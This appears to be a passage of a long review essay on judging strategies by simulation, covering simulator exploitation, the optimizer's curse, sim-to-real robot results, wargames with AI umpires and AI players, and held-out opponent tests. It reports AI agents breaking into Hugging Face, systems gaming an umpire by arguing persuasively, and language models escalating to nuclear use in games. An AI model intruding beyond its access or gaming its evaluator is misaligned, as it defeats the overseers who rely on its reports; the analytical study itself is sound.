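A single large error in a simulator can lead training to a bad strategy, even if the simulator is accurate everywhere else. Suppose a strategy has 100 possible actions. The simulator correctly values 99 of them at 0.5, but it values the last one at 0.9 when its real value is 0.1. For a strategy that picks actions at random, the simulated value is 0.504 and the real value is 0.496, so the simulator looks very accurate. But training in the simulator will settle on the last action, which scores 0.9 there and 0.1 in reality.

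Developers commonly build several simulators from the same data and distrust results on which the simulators disagree, or penalise a strategy for actions far from those in the data. Both precautions help, but simulators built from the same data may share an error, and the penalty also discourages good new actions.

Dann and colleagues propose to change what developers train the simulator to do. The usual aim is to predict the next state accurately on average. Theirs is to make the following number as small as possible:

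largest value, over all strategies, of |value in reality − value in the simulator|

This makes training a zero-sum game. One player chooses the simulator, and the other chooses the strategy whose real and simulated values differ most. A simulator can do well in this game while ignoring details that don't affect any payoff, such as static on a background television.

Going through every strategy would take too long, so their algorithm looks for the simulator's errors directly:

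1. Collect data from the real environment and train the simulator on it.
2. Train a second network, the critic, to tell real outcomes from simulated ones.
3. Use the critic to estimate the simulator's error in each situation, and train an agent to reach situations where the error is large.
4. Collect new real data in those situations, retrain the simulator and repeat.

They prove that, for any strategy, the gap is at most a constant times the largest error such an agent could accumulate. In a small test, the agent had to cross a room through a narrow opening in a wall, with a strong wind in and around it. Data from random movement rarely included the opening, so the first simulator got the wind wrong. The critic identified the problem, and new data corrected it.

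They then compared the method with ordinary training on five simulated bodies, such as a hopping leg and a swimmer. The initial data contained too few examples of difficult situations, such as hitting the ground or reaching the limit of a joint. In those situations, the prediction error from ordinary training was 1.55 to 2.20 times as large as the new method's. On a pendulum task, the new method had a higher average error than ordinary training, but its error in the difficult situations was less than half as large. The comparison gave the new method an advantage, since it could collect more data where its predictions were poor and the ordinary simulator could not.

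In another experiment, which was fairer and closer to actual use, both methods had a million steps in the real environment to build a simulator. The ordinary method collected its data by pursuing high rewards. Dann and colleagues then trained new strategies entirely inside each simulator and tested them in the real environment. The strategies trained with the new method came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, while those trained with the ordinary method failed on three.

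The "real environment" in these experiments was a physics simulator, MuJoCo, so the algorithm could visit any situation where an error seemed likely. The paper notes that its guarantee does not hold if the data miss the states that an adversary will visit. A developer of a patrol simulator can't stage huge numbers of real attacks on an airport to find out where the simulator is wrong.

### The best of a thousand strategies

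Choosing the highest-scoring of many strategies inflates the winner's score, even if none of them was trained in the simulator. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that analysts who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased, because that option probably ranked first partly by chance.

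The effect grows slowly with the number of strategies. Suppose all the strategies are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest-scoring of 3 strategies will look 0.85σ too good, the highest of 100 about 2.5σ, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2σ. For example, suppose 1,000 patrol schedules would each catch half of all attackers, and evaluators test each schedule in 100 simulated attacks. Then σ is 5 percentage points, and the highest-scoring schedule will appear to catch about 66% of attackers on average.

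The inflation is smaller when one option really is much better, because that option would win without luck. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which fixes an error in some of the original numbers, the winner looks 0.56σ too good on average when two options are equally good, but only 0.06σ too good when one is better by 3σ.

If the noise comes only from random events in the simulator, the simplest fix is to test the winner again in fresh runs. Analysts can also correct the original estimates by moving each one towards the average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The method compares the variation in the estimates with the variation that noise alone would produce. Suppose the true capture rates of the 1,000 schedules also vary, with a standard deviation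 of 5 points around 50%. The winner will then appear to catch about 73%. Half of the variance in the estimates is noise, so the correction halves the winner's lead over the average and lowers its estimate to about 61%.

Simulator errors that raise some strategies' scores and lower others' can inflate the winner's score in the same way. Choosing the strategy with the highest score then partly selects for errors that raise its score. Fresh runs don't help because they repeat the same errors. Applying the Bayesian correction would require knowing how much the errors vary between strategies, which is usually unknown.

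Backtested trading rules are another case. A backtest applies a rule to past prices to see what it would have earned. Someone who tries thousands of rules on the same prices will find some that look very profitable, even if none can predict anything. There are no fresh runs to check them on, because each market has only one history. The person reporting the winning rule may also not know, or not mention, how many other rules people tried on the same data.

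### Measured gaps for robots

Robotics researchers can measure the simulation gap by running the same control program in a simulator and on a real robot. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a single video of a real scene into a simulated copy. They tested up to five programs on each of seven robot-arm tasks, in both the real scene and the copy. The averages in this table are calculated from their published success rates.

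| Task | Programs tested | Average real success | Average simulated success | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 3 | 80% | 33% | 0.88 |
| Store marker | 3 | 47% | 8% | 0.92 |
| Throw away trash | 3 | 23% | 1% | 0.91 |
| Serve fruits | 5 | 25% | 30% | 0.96 |
| Cup in bowl | 5 | 90% | 74% | 0.91 |
| Marker in cup | 5 | 67% | 65% | 0.99 |
| Clear table | 5 | 13% | 21% | 0.81 |

On the first three tasks, the simulated scores were far too low. One program stacked the dishes every time in reality but 34% of the time in the simulator. On the other four tasks, the two scores differed by 9 percentage points on average. The simulator mostly ranked the programs correctly on all seven tasks, with an average correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real scores. Each correlation used only three programs, and with so few, unrelated scores would give a correlation above 0.9 about one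 time in seven. But it's unlikely that all seven tasks would agree this well by chance.

Some of the low scores came from early failures that kept the robot from finishing the rest of the task. When the researchers started the marker task with the drawer already open, one program's success rate in simulation rose from 4% to 52%. Its success rate on the whole task in the real environment was 48%.

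The accuracy of the ranking also depends on the simulator. Ranawaka and colleagues tested the same programs in an earlier simulator, PolaRiS. On the cup task, PolaRiS gave its highest score to the program that did worst in reality, and the correlation between simulated and real results was −0.40.

The ranking in SimFoundry's own scenes became unreliable when some programs had trained in those scenes. The next table compares two versions of π0.5, one trained on simulated examples from SimFoundry and the other on real examples.

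| Task | Simulator-trained: simulated score | Simulator-trained: real score | Real-trained: simulated score | Real-trained: real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 88% | 96% | 64% | 100% |
| Store marker | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Throw away trash | 48% | 20% | 4% | 48% |

The simulator-trained version did better than the version with real training on every task in the simulator but worse on every task in reality, though the real difference on the dishware task was small. The gap between simulation and reality was even larger for a program trained from scratch for another robot, which threw away the trash in 97% of simulated attempts and in none of the real ones. After it was trained with nine more variants of the objects, its real success rate rose to 28% while its simulated success rate stayed at 97%.

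Developers often evaluate a learned strategy in the same simulator that trained it. The high correlations don't justify trusting SimFoundry's rankings in that case, because they come from programs that had not trained in SimFoundry.

The direction of the error also varies between simulators. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator that predicts video of what a robot will see next (*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*). They took programs trained on real data and tested them from 20 starting positions per task. Simulated and real scores were strongly correlated on all four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly too high on three. Evaluators therefore can't raise simulated scores on the assumption that they are generally too low.

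### Racing drones against each other

None of those robots had an opponent. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained drone pilots in a simulator and then raced them against each other with real drones. Their main pilot learned by racing an opponent and was rewarded mainly for passing gates and finishing laps ahead of it. A standard pilot learned alone and was rewarded for flying quickly towards the next gate. Each pair of pilots flew 50 simulated races on each track and three real races on a figure-eight track.

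In the simulator, the main pilot won all 50 races against the standard pilot on that track. Neither crashed in the simulated tests, but both crashed in reality. The main pilot still beat the standard pilot in their direct real-world races, but the two tied for the highest average win rate because of a third pilot, which had been trained with different rewards and flew badly on real hardware. The third pilot lost to its other opponents, but all three of its races against the main pilot were draws because both drones crashed. In two of those races, the main pilot was clearly ahead when the third pilot's behaviour caused the main pilot to crash.

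The main pilot had won 66% of its simulated races against this opponent. At that rate, it would have had only a 4% chance of winning none of the three real races. Three races are too few to estimate its real win rate, but they suggest that the simulated rate was too high.

The evaluators had the opponent's actual program, which most evaluators of security or military systems can't expect to have. The simulation still failed to predict the races because the opponent flew differently on a real drone, which put the main pilot in situations it hadn't encountered in training. Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that dependence on another agent makes it hard to predict how a strategy will perform against new opponents.

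### When rankings are safer than scores

The robot results suggest that simulated rankings are often more reliable than simulated success rates. The reason is that some errors cancel in a comparison:

real lead of A over B = simulated lead + (gap for A − gap for B)

If the simulated gripper is too slippery, for example, every program drops more objects than it would in reality. The scores fall, but the best program may still rank first. The gaps between simulated and real scores are less likely to cancel out if the programs handle objects differently, and they don't cancel out if one program has learned to use the simulator's errors. Unless evaluators know that the gaps are similar, they can be sure that one program is better than another only if its simulated lead is larger than the largest possible gaps for the two programs combined. With e = 0.01 and 50 steps, that means a lead of 21 points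 out of 50.

An airport needs only a ranking to choose between two schedules with the same number of officers. To decide whether a schedule is good enough to do without some of those officers, it needs to know how many attackers the schedule would actually stop.

The robotics researchers could tell which simulated results to trust only because they also had real results, which in SimFoundry's case covered 29 pairs of programs and tasks. Developers of a war simulator have no such results. They can compare parts of the simulator with measurements, such as the range of a radar or the speed of a convoy, but they can't do the same for the decisions an enemy would make against a plan nobody has carried out. They can check whether the simulator reproduces a past war, but they may have adjusted it until it did. They can also vary doubtful inputs and see whether the ranking changes, as researchers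 have done with the airport model, but this doesn't test the effect of factors the simulator leaves out. In wargames where a person rather than a program decides what each move achieves, there is no fixed set of probabilities to compare with reality.

The simulation gap is the real value minus the simulated value, so calculating it requires an estimate of the real value. Anyone who had a good estimate would have little need for the simulator. For a war plan or a counterterrorism patrol, evaluators can calculate the sampling error precisely, but they can't quantify the gap.

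## Wargames judged by umpires

Many military questions, such as whether an ally would stay in a war after losing a port, have no rules that a program could apply. In a wargame, an adjudicator, or umpire, answers such questions by deciding what each move achieves. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) uses Peter Perla's definition of a wargame as a model of warfare without real forces, in which the players' decisions and the events affect each other.

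### From orders to results

The US Naval War College has run wargames since 1887. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, describe how a typical game there works:

1. The players on each side choose a course of action and write orders.
2. A team of adjudicators, often experts in the relevant fields, decides what happened. They use the best data available and their own judgement, and sometimes dice.
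3. The players learn the result and plan their next move from the new situation.

Political moves often need a looser format, the matrix game. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* describes how a player argues that an action will work, the opposing side argues that it won't, and the referee sets a probability before rolling dice. Suppose a player tries to persuade a neighbouring country to close its airspace, and the referee puts the chance at 40%. Unlike the probability of a card in poker, which the rules fix, the 40% is only the referee's opinion, and a different referee might have said 70%.

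### How much freedom the umpire has

The Prussian wargames of the 1820s used tables and dice to settle each clash. By the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgement, because the rules were too slow for realistic operations. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) recounts this history and explains the terms wargamers use today, which come from the Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook*.

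In rigid adjudication, rules and data that the designers set in advance determine the results. If a missile salvo is fired at an aircraft carrier, for example, the umpire looks up the odds in a table and rolls a die. Semi-rigid adjudication works the same way, except that the lead umpire can change or overrule the result, perhaps because the crew had an hour's warning. In free adjudication, the umpires have no table and use their professional judgement and experience to decide whether the carrier survives.

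A panel can also estimate the odds. Epstein describes a method from the wargame designer Tom Mouat in which every participant privately writes down a probability, and they all reveal their numbers at once. The median sets the odds for the dice roll. If five people write 20%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 90%, the median is 30%, while the one extreme answer raises the average to 42%. Mouat also records how far apart the answers are, since disagreement among experts is informative.

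### The umpire as the dominant player

Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the common adjudication methods become unreliable on problems with little experience or data behind them, such as a regional nuclear conflict. A 2011 version of the paper notes that physics and statistics from small-unit combat supply rules for familiar engagements, but no such statistics exist for a nuclear exchange. He blames the unreliability partly on the assumption that adjudicators are impartial controllers. He considers them the dominant players, because they decide what every move achieves and therefore what situation everyone faces next.

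This makes the value of a strategy in a wargame depend on the umpire:

V(s; opponents, umpire)

An umpire who wrongly believes that bombing breaks an enemy's will to fight will reward plans built around bombing. Replaying the game with the same umpire would repeat the error, just as extra runs repeat a simulator's errors. Downes-Martin proposes analysing the umpires' behaviour in the same way as the players'. He also criticises games designed mainly to produce decisions, because he considers the reasons behind the decisions more useful.

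Many practitioners would object to scoring a strategy by its wargame results at all. Compton and his co-authors, all from the Naval War College, write that wargames produce qualitative insights into strategy, risk and decision-making. They say that wargames are not predictive models and that people who look for quantitative rigour in them misunderstand them. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that good designers treat a game as an expensive, one-time research project whose ending may matter less than what happened during play.

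Compton and colleagues support their case with Admiral Chester Nimitz's remark that officers at the college had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. The remark is good evidence that wargames can prepare people for a wide range of events. But it's weak evidence that officers could use the games to tell good plans from bad ones, because if they played the war in that many ways, most of the games must have gone differently from the real war.

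### Ruling twice on the same action

AI umpires make it practical to play or re-judge hundreds of games, so researchers can now measure how much the results depend on the umpire. Epstein measured this using 378 player actions from nine games of one matrix-style exercise. The exercise covered the aftermath of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and its roles included the lab, the investigators and a regulator. The players' actions came from a fixed script, so they did not change in response to the rulings.

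For each action, the script gave the player's estimate of its chance of success and a list of arguments for and against. The adjudicator turned these into a target number and a modifier. The action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reached the target. The exercise's own rulebook used this formula, rounded to a whole number:

target = (100 − stated chance in %) / 5 + 1

The modifier was the number of arguments for minus the number against, limited to between −3 and +3, plus an adjustment for resources. In one case, a player stated a 60% chance, which gave a target of 9. The roll was 10 and the modifier was 2, so the action succeeded with a total of 12. Epstein then gave the same action and roll to an AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and let it set the target and modifier. It chose a target of 12 and no modifier, so the action failed.

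Epstein repeated this for all 378 actions, always keeping the original die rolls. Applying the rulebook alone was the rigid method. Under the semi-rigid method, an AI judge started from the rulebook's numbers and could adjust them. Under the free method, the judge set the numbers on its own. The last method was a panel of four AI judges from different developers, which took the median of their answers. Epstein later ran four of the combinations again to see how often a judge would contradict itself. The results for Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 were:

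| Adjudicator | Outcomes changed when the same judge ruled again | Outcomes that differed from the rulebook's | Successes out of 378 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook (rigid) | None | – | 271 |
| Opus 5, semi-rigid | 2.9% | 19 | 258 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, semi-rigid | 6.1% | 18 | 279 |
| Opus 5, free | 15.9% | 47 | 280 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free | 13.5% | 44 | 251 |
| Panel of four | Not measured | 40 | 279 |

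Under the free method, each judge reversed about one outcome in seven when shown the same action and the same roll again. These reversals can matter a great deal for a plan that needs several actions to succeed. Suppose a plan depends on five actions, and each ruling changes independently at the rate for its method. If the same judge rules on all five again, the chance that at least one outcome changes is more than half under the free method and between 14% and 27% under the semi-rigid method.

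Switching judges changed outcomes only slightly more often than asking the same judge again. Under the free method, Opus and Gemini disagreed on 17.5% of outcomes, but the judges' own inconsistency would produce disagreement on about 14.7%. The remaining gap of about three percentage points was similar under the semi-rigid method. Nine games are too few to confirm a gap that small.

The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the number of successes rose by only 8, from 271 to 279. Comparing only the success rates, 72% and 74%, would miss most of the disagreement. A strategy's result may depend on which actions succeed, so two umpires with the same success rate can still pick different winners.

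Epstein also checked whether the changes affected the exercise's published findings. One finding, that a new generation of AI agents takes up the work of its predecessors, held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. It depended on only 15 rulings, and the number of games in which it held changed for every judge that ruled a second time. Another finding, that a condition on releasing future agents is adopted, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games in every run but one, where it held in eight. Counting the rulings behind a conclusion is an easy way to see how fragile it is.

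The panel gave no useful warning about doubtful cases. Disagreement among the judges over an action had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's. The judges could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

All these figures measure whether the rulings are stable, not whether they are correct. Nobody knows what the right rulings were, and no human umpires judged the same actions. A judge who made the same mistake every time would look perfectly stable. The rulebook is a stable method but a poor one, because it bases the target on the player's own estimate. A player who claims a 95% chance gets a target of 2 instead of 9. The scripted players could not exploit this, but a system trained under this rulebook would probably learn to claim high odds and list many arguments in its own favour.

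### AI systems as players

AI systems can also act as players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a platform on which language models play open-ended wargames. An AI player may be the strategy that evaluators want to test, or it may stand in for the enemy, in which case it is useful only if it acts roughly as the real enemy would.

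*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of language models with people in a wargame. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait, and three OpenAI models then simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9 actions, respectively. The models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts, but not consistently. They were more likely to order troops to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of an AI weapon for targeting.

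The models were also poor at playing different kinds of people. Telling them that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may play characters better. The game had no real adjudication, because actions in the first move did not affect the second. The study compared what people and models chose but did not test whether those choices worked.

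### Nuclear use in 20 of 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played one of these games against a copy of itself. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action at the same time, and the two did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

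At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The only exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a rule that simulated accidents made its chosen action more extreme.

Payne's game used a program instead of an umpire. Each turn, the program moved territory towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, by an amount that depended on the gap between the two actions. A side won if its lead in territory grew large enough. Escalating therefore tended to help a side win, and conceding usually lost it territory. Both sides could see the results of earlier turns, so a model could learn this during play without being told the formula. The absence of concessions is less surprising under this rule than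 it would be in a real crisis, where a nuclear strike that gained territory might still be a disaster for the side that launched it.

Deadlines also affected which model won. These are the results of the games between different models:

| Model | Wins–losses without a deadline | Wins–losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |

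The ranking of the three models reversed completely between the open-ended games and the games with deadlines, and an evaluator who had run only the open-ended games would have ranked GPT-5.2 last. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in those games, and its opponents took advantage of this. When it faced certain defeat at a deadline, it escalated sharply and often won. The sample is small, and the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal.

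### Why AI players escalate

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, think the cause is that language models learn from a one-sided written record and reproduce it. The classic books on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats, resolve and coercion, and much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials discuss their doubts in private, and those discussions rarely become training text.

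*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that AI players may escalate because of how the games are designed. In its games, AI players acted for two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. In the first version, both sides set their own goals and avoided war, though there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

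This result suggests that goals matter, but each version was run only a few times. Suppose there had been three runs with the explicit objective and three without it, and three of the six had turned nuclear. The chance that all three nuclear games would fall in the same version by luck alone is one in ten, so even the clearest possible result from so few runs would be weak evidence.

Comparing this game with Payne's raises a different problem, because the two games differed in more than one way. Payne's models had roles such as aggressor and chose moves from a menu, while League and Dawson's players at first set their own goals and could describe any move they liked. Either difference could explain why one game turned nuclear much more often. Running both games more times would not show which difference was responsible, because both would remain.

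Payne's results suggest that a model's training and the game's incentives probably both affect how the model plays, though nobody has measured how much each contributes. The three models behaved differently in the same game, so the game's design can't explain everything. Training can't either, because GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all its deadline games, with the same training in both.

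League and Dawson propose an experiment to measure part of this. It would use one version of one model and one scenario, and separately vary whether the game sets the goals and whether players choose from a menu. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs. With 300 runs split evenly, the difference in nuclear use between games with and without set goals would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, small enough to detect a large effect. The experiment would not directly test the training-text explanation. To do that, researchers would have to train similar models on different texts and have them play the same game.

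Panda and Reddie also argue that games between AI models provide data about the models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson agree, but they expect future leaders to rely on AI advice, which would make the models' behaviour worth studying in itself. An AI player can therefore be a realistic stand-in for a government that follows AI advice, but not for one that doesn't.

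### An adversary that was too reasonable

An AI player in another wargame had the opposite fault. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game in which 15 military representatives of NATO countries faced an AI playing Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that the AI was an off-the-shelf model, "ChatGPT 4.0", with a structured prompt about Russian priorities and institutions.

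When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the United Nations and released staged video of the boarding. The NATO players recognised this mixture of pressure and deniability from real Russian behaviour. But Russia specialists who reviewed the game found the AI too logical and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion, and they would expect more volatility and risk-taking from the Kremlin. The AI also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, although Russia doesn't export any to Poland.

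Wolfe gives two likely reasons for the restraint. The prompt included a penalty for escalation, and language models tend to produce reasonable, consensus-style answers because they learn from a broad range of text. Panda and Reddie use training text to explain why models escalate, whereas Wolfe uses it to explain why this one didn't. They could both be right about different parts of the text, but an explanation that fits either result is hard to test. The penalty in the prompt is a simpler explanation, and the institute could test it by rerunning the game without the penalty.

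The only evidence of how realistic this Russia was comes from the opinions of the NATO players and the specialists. Wolfe acknowledges that validating such behaviour "remains inherently difficult". Human stand-ins have similar problems. In an earlier game about Taiwan, Americans played the Chinese side, and the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) warns that these players may have assumed Chinese leaders would think like Americans.

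Human players differ from one another, so an evaluator who recruits several teams will see a range of behaviour, but every copy of one AI model has the same biases. League and Dawson compare running a single model a thousand times to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation in the game. A strategy could beat such an opponent a thousand times just by preparing for the invasion.

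### What a win is worth

Suppose a learned strategy wins eight out of ten umpired games against an AI playing the enemy. The strategy may be good, but the same score could also result from an umpire's bias toward that kind of plan, or from an AI that was easier to beat than the real enemy.

Evaluators can check how much the score depends on the umpire and the opponent. They can ask other umpires to rule on the recorded actions with the same die rolls, as Epstein did, and see how many of the eight wins are still wins. This is only a first approximation, because in a live game the players would have responded to the new rulings. Evaluators can also replay the games against human teams and other AI models, with and without a deadline. If the strategy keeps winning, they can be more confident that the result doesn't depend on one umpire or one opponent, though it could still depend on a belief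 that all the umpires share.

A win is weaker evidence of a good strategy if the strategy was learned from the same umpire's rulings. A system rewarded by an AI umpire can increase its reward by finding better plans or by describing its plans more persuasively. The latter would be a form of simulator exploitation, with flaws in the umpire's judgement taking the place of errors in the simulator. The final games therefore need umpires who took no part in the training.

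A loss can be more useful than a win if it reveals a specific countermove. In Go, the rules decide who won, so an attacker that beats a program proves that the program has a weakness. In a wargame, the countermove reveals a weakness only if the umpire ruled correctly. Analysts can often check that one ruling without predicting the whole war. If the enemy defeats a landing by mining a strait, analysts can find out how many mines the enemy has, how quickly it could lay them and how long it would take to clear a path.

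## Held-out scenarios and unfamiliar opponents

A strategy may score well because it fits the quirks of its training rather than because it is good at winning the contest. The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test on held-out cases. When a strategy faces opponents, evaluators need to hold out both situations and opponents, because a strategy that works in new situations may still fail against new opponents.

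### What a random sample guarantees

Suppose evaluators draw 200 scenarios at random from the situations in which a strategy will have to act, and the strategy succeeds in 180 of them. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this 90% is likely to be from the true success rate. For n scenarios,

chance of an error of t or more ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 200 gives t = 0.096, so the 95% margin is ±9.6 percentage points. The inequality requires only that draws are independent and scores lie between 0 and 1, so it also works for payoffs rescaled to that range. For plain successes and failures, the Wilson interval is narrower, from 85% to 93%. Reducing Hoeffding's margin to one point would take about 18,400 scenarios.

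The estimate remains useful if the future mix of situations differs slightly from the mix in the test. If the total variation distance between the two mixes is d, the true success rate can fall by at most d. A change in the weather or in passenger numbers that shifts the mix by 0.05 lowers the success rate by at most five percentage points.

### An opponent who picks the scenario

An opponent can shift the mix much further. Suppose the strategy always fails in 10% of situations, and an opponent who has found them steers a share q of all encounters there. If the rest still arise at random,

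success rate = (1 − q) × 90%

Steering half the encounters cuts the success rate to 45%, and steering all of them cuts it to zero. The test score would still be 90%, and using 18,400 scenarios would only make that estimate more precise.

If a strategy fails in 10% of situations, an attacker who tries situations at random will find a failure after ten attempts on average. Even a perfect test score doesn't rule out failures. After 200 successes in 200 trials, the strategy could still fail in up to 1.5% of situations (at 95% confidence), and an opponent who finds one of these can exploit it repeatedly.

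Evaluators can partly fix the test by separating what the opponent controls from what it doesn't. At an airport, the weather is random but the attacker chooses the gate. Suppose a schedule stops 95% of attackers at each of four gates and 70% at the fifth. The average over random gates is 90%, but the relevant figure is 70% because the attacker can choose the fifth gate. Testing each gate separately takes more data, since 200 scenarios spread over five gates leave only 40 per gate, with a margin of error of about ±21 points. It also works only if the evaluators thought to sort the scenarios by gate. If the weakness is a combination of gate, hour and disguise that nobody listed, the evaluators have to search for it by training an attacker against the strategy.

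### Holding out the opponents

Strategies can also fail in a familiar setting when the other players are unfamiliar. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a set of tests for this problem. It gives the example of a maker of self-driving cars, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In either case, the cars have to operate well alongside other companies' cars and human drivers.

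Melting Pot has 21 games, for between two and sixteen players, and about 85 test scenarios. The protocol works like this:

1. Developers train a group of agents in a game, with unlimited access to its map and rules.
2. The evaluators separately train other players, called bots, which the agents never meet in training.
3. The evaluators mix agents and bots in the same game. The agents get no further training.
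4. The score is the average reward of the tested agents, leaving out the bots.

In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, which tests whether their way of playing still works when a few unfamiliar bots are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to how the bots play. A third mode fills every place with copies of one agent to test what happens when every player behaves the same way.

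Leibo and colleagues made the bots by rewarding them for particular events in the game and chaining the resulting behaviours together with simple code. One bot cleans a shared river only if others are cleaning it too. A new set of players already changes the problem that the tested agents face, so researchers can make new bots instead of designing a new game for every test, which would be much harder.

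The tests exposed failures that training scores had not shown. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise their own reward and others, called prosocial, to maximise the group's. In two coordination games, including a version of the Bach or Stravinsky choice, two kinds of prosocial agent scored about as well in training as their selfish counterparts. With unfamiliar bots, the prosocial agents' scores fell closer to those of an agent that moves at random. They had trained only with cooperators, so bots that didn't cooperate could exploit them. In Clean Up, the game with the shared river, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

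A good Melting Pot score is not evidence that a strategy is hard to exploit, because the bots are unfamiliar to the tested agents but were not trained to beat them. Similarly, defended Go programs could resist an old attacker and still lose to a newly trained one.

The number of held-out opponents also limits the conclusions. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests agents in a Melting Pot mining game with three official bots they had not met in training. More games would measure performance with those three bots more precisely, but three bots are a very small sample of all possible partners. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random, Hoeffding's margin for a success rate would be ±78 percentage points.

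### Successors for language models

The 2024 Concordia Contest applied the design to agents that negotiate and persuade in ordinary language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation, including haggling over prices, organising a strike and forming an alliance between two villages. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2, so that richer teams couldn't win by paying for a better one. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios with other players the teams had not seen.

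The average agent got 43% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple "rational agent" baseline. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones, which Smith and colleagues consider a possible sign of overfitting. The contest changed both the scenarios and the players, so it is unclear which caused the drop. Running the old scenarios with new players, and the new scenarios with old players, would separate their effects.

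In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) went further and hid some of the rules. Their version of Clean Up has 16 possible pairs of tools, and seven of them have a cleaning effect that players must discover by trying them. There are 57,657,600 ways to assign the effects. A second game, in which players share an orchard that dies if they overharvest it, has about 60 million possible sets of hidden rules. Each set of rules stays fixed for five rounds, and players keep notes from one round to the next.

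Guo and colleagues tested eight language models, each in a team of five copies of itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the best results in both games. They then put five different models in one team. In the river game, Claude kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and it earned far less than it had with its own copies. In the orchard, it learned that the others would eat whatever it left to regrow, so it stopped holding back and earned about as much as they did. An evaluator who had tested Claude only with copies of itself would have badly overestimated its reward in a mixed team.

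Memorising the answers is nearly impossible because there are tens of millions of rule sets, but the precision of the results depends on how many the evaluators sample. Guo and colleagues sampled three per game. The large differences are probably real, especially since the players' notes explain them, but the exact ranking of similar models could easily change with three other rule sets.

### A game invented for the test

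Developers can't train a model on a game that doesn't exist yet. For *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) wrote a new strategy game, hexfolk, in November 2026. Two players expand across an island of hexagonal tiles, earning money from cities and spending it on units and technologies. A player wins by capturing the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds.

Lucca also pre-registered the study, publishing his questions and expected answers before playing the games they concerned. A number called a seed determines each game's map and dice. He used seeds 1 to 1,000 for development and kept 100 others for the test, in which every pairing played each map from both sides.

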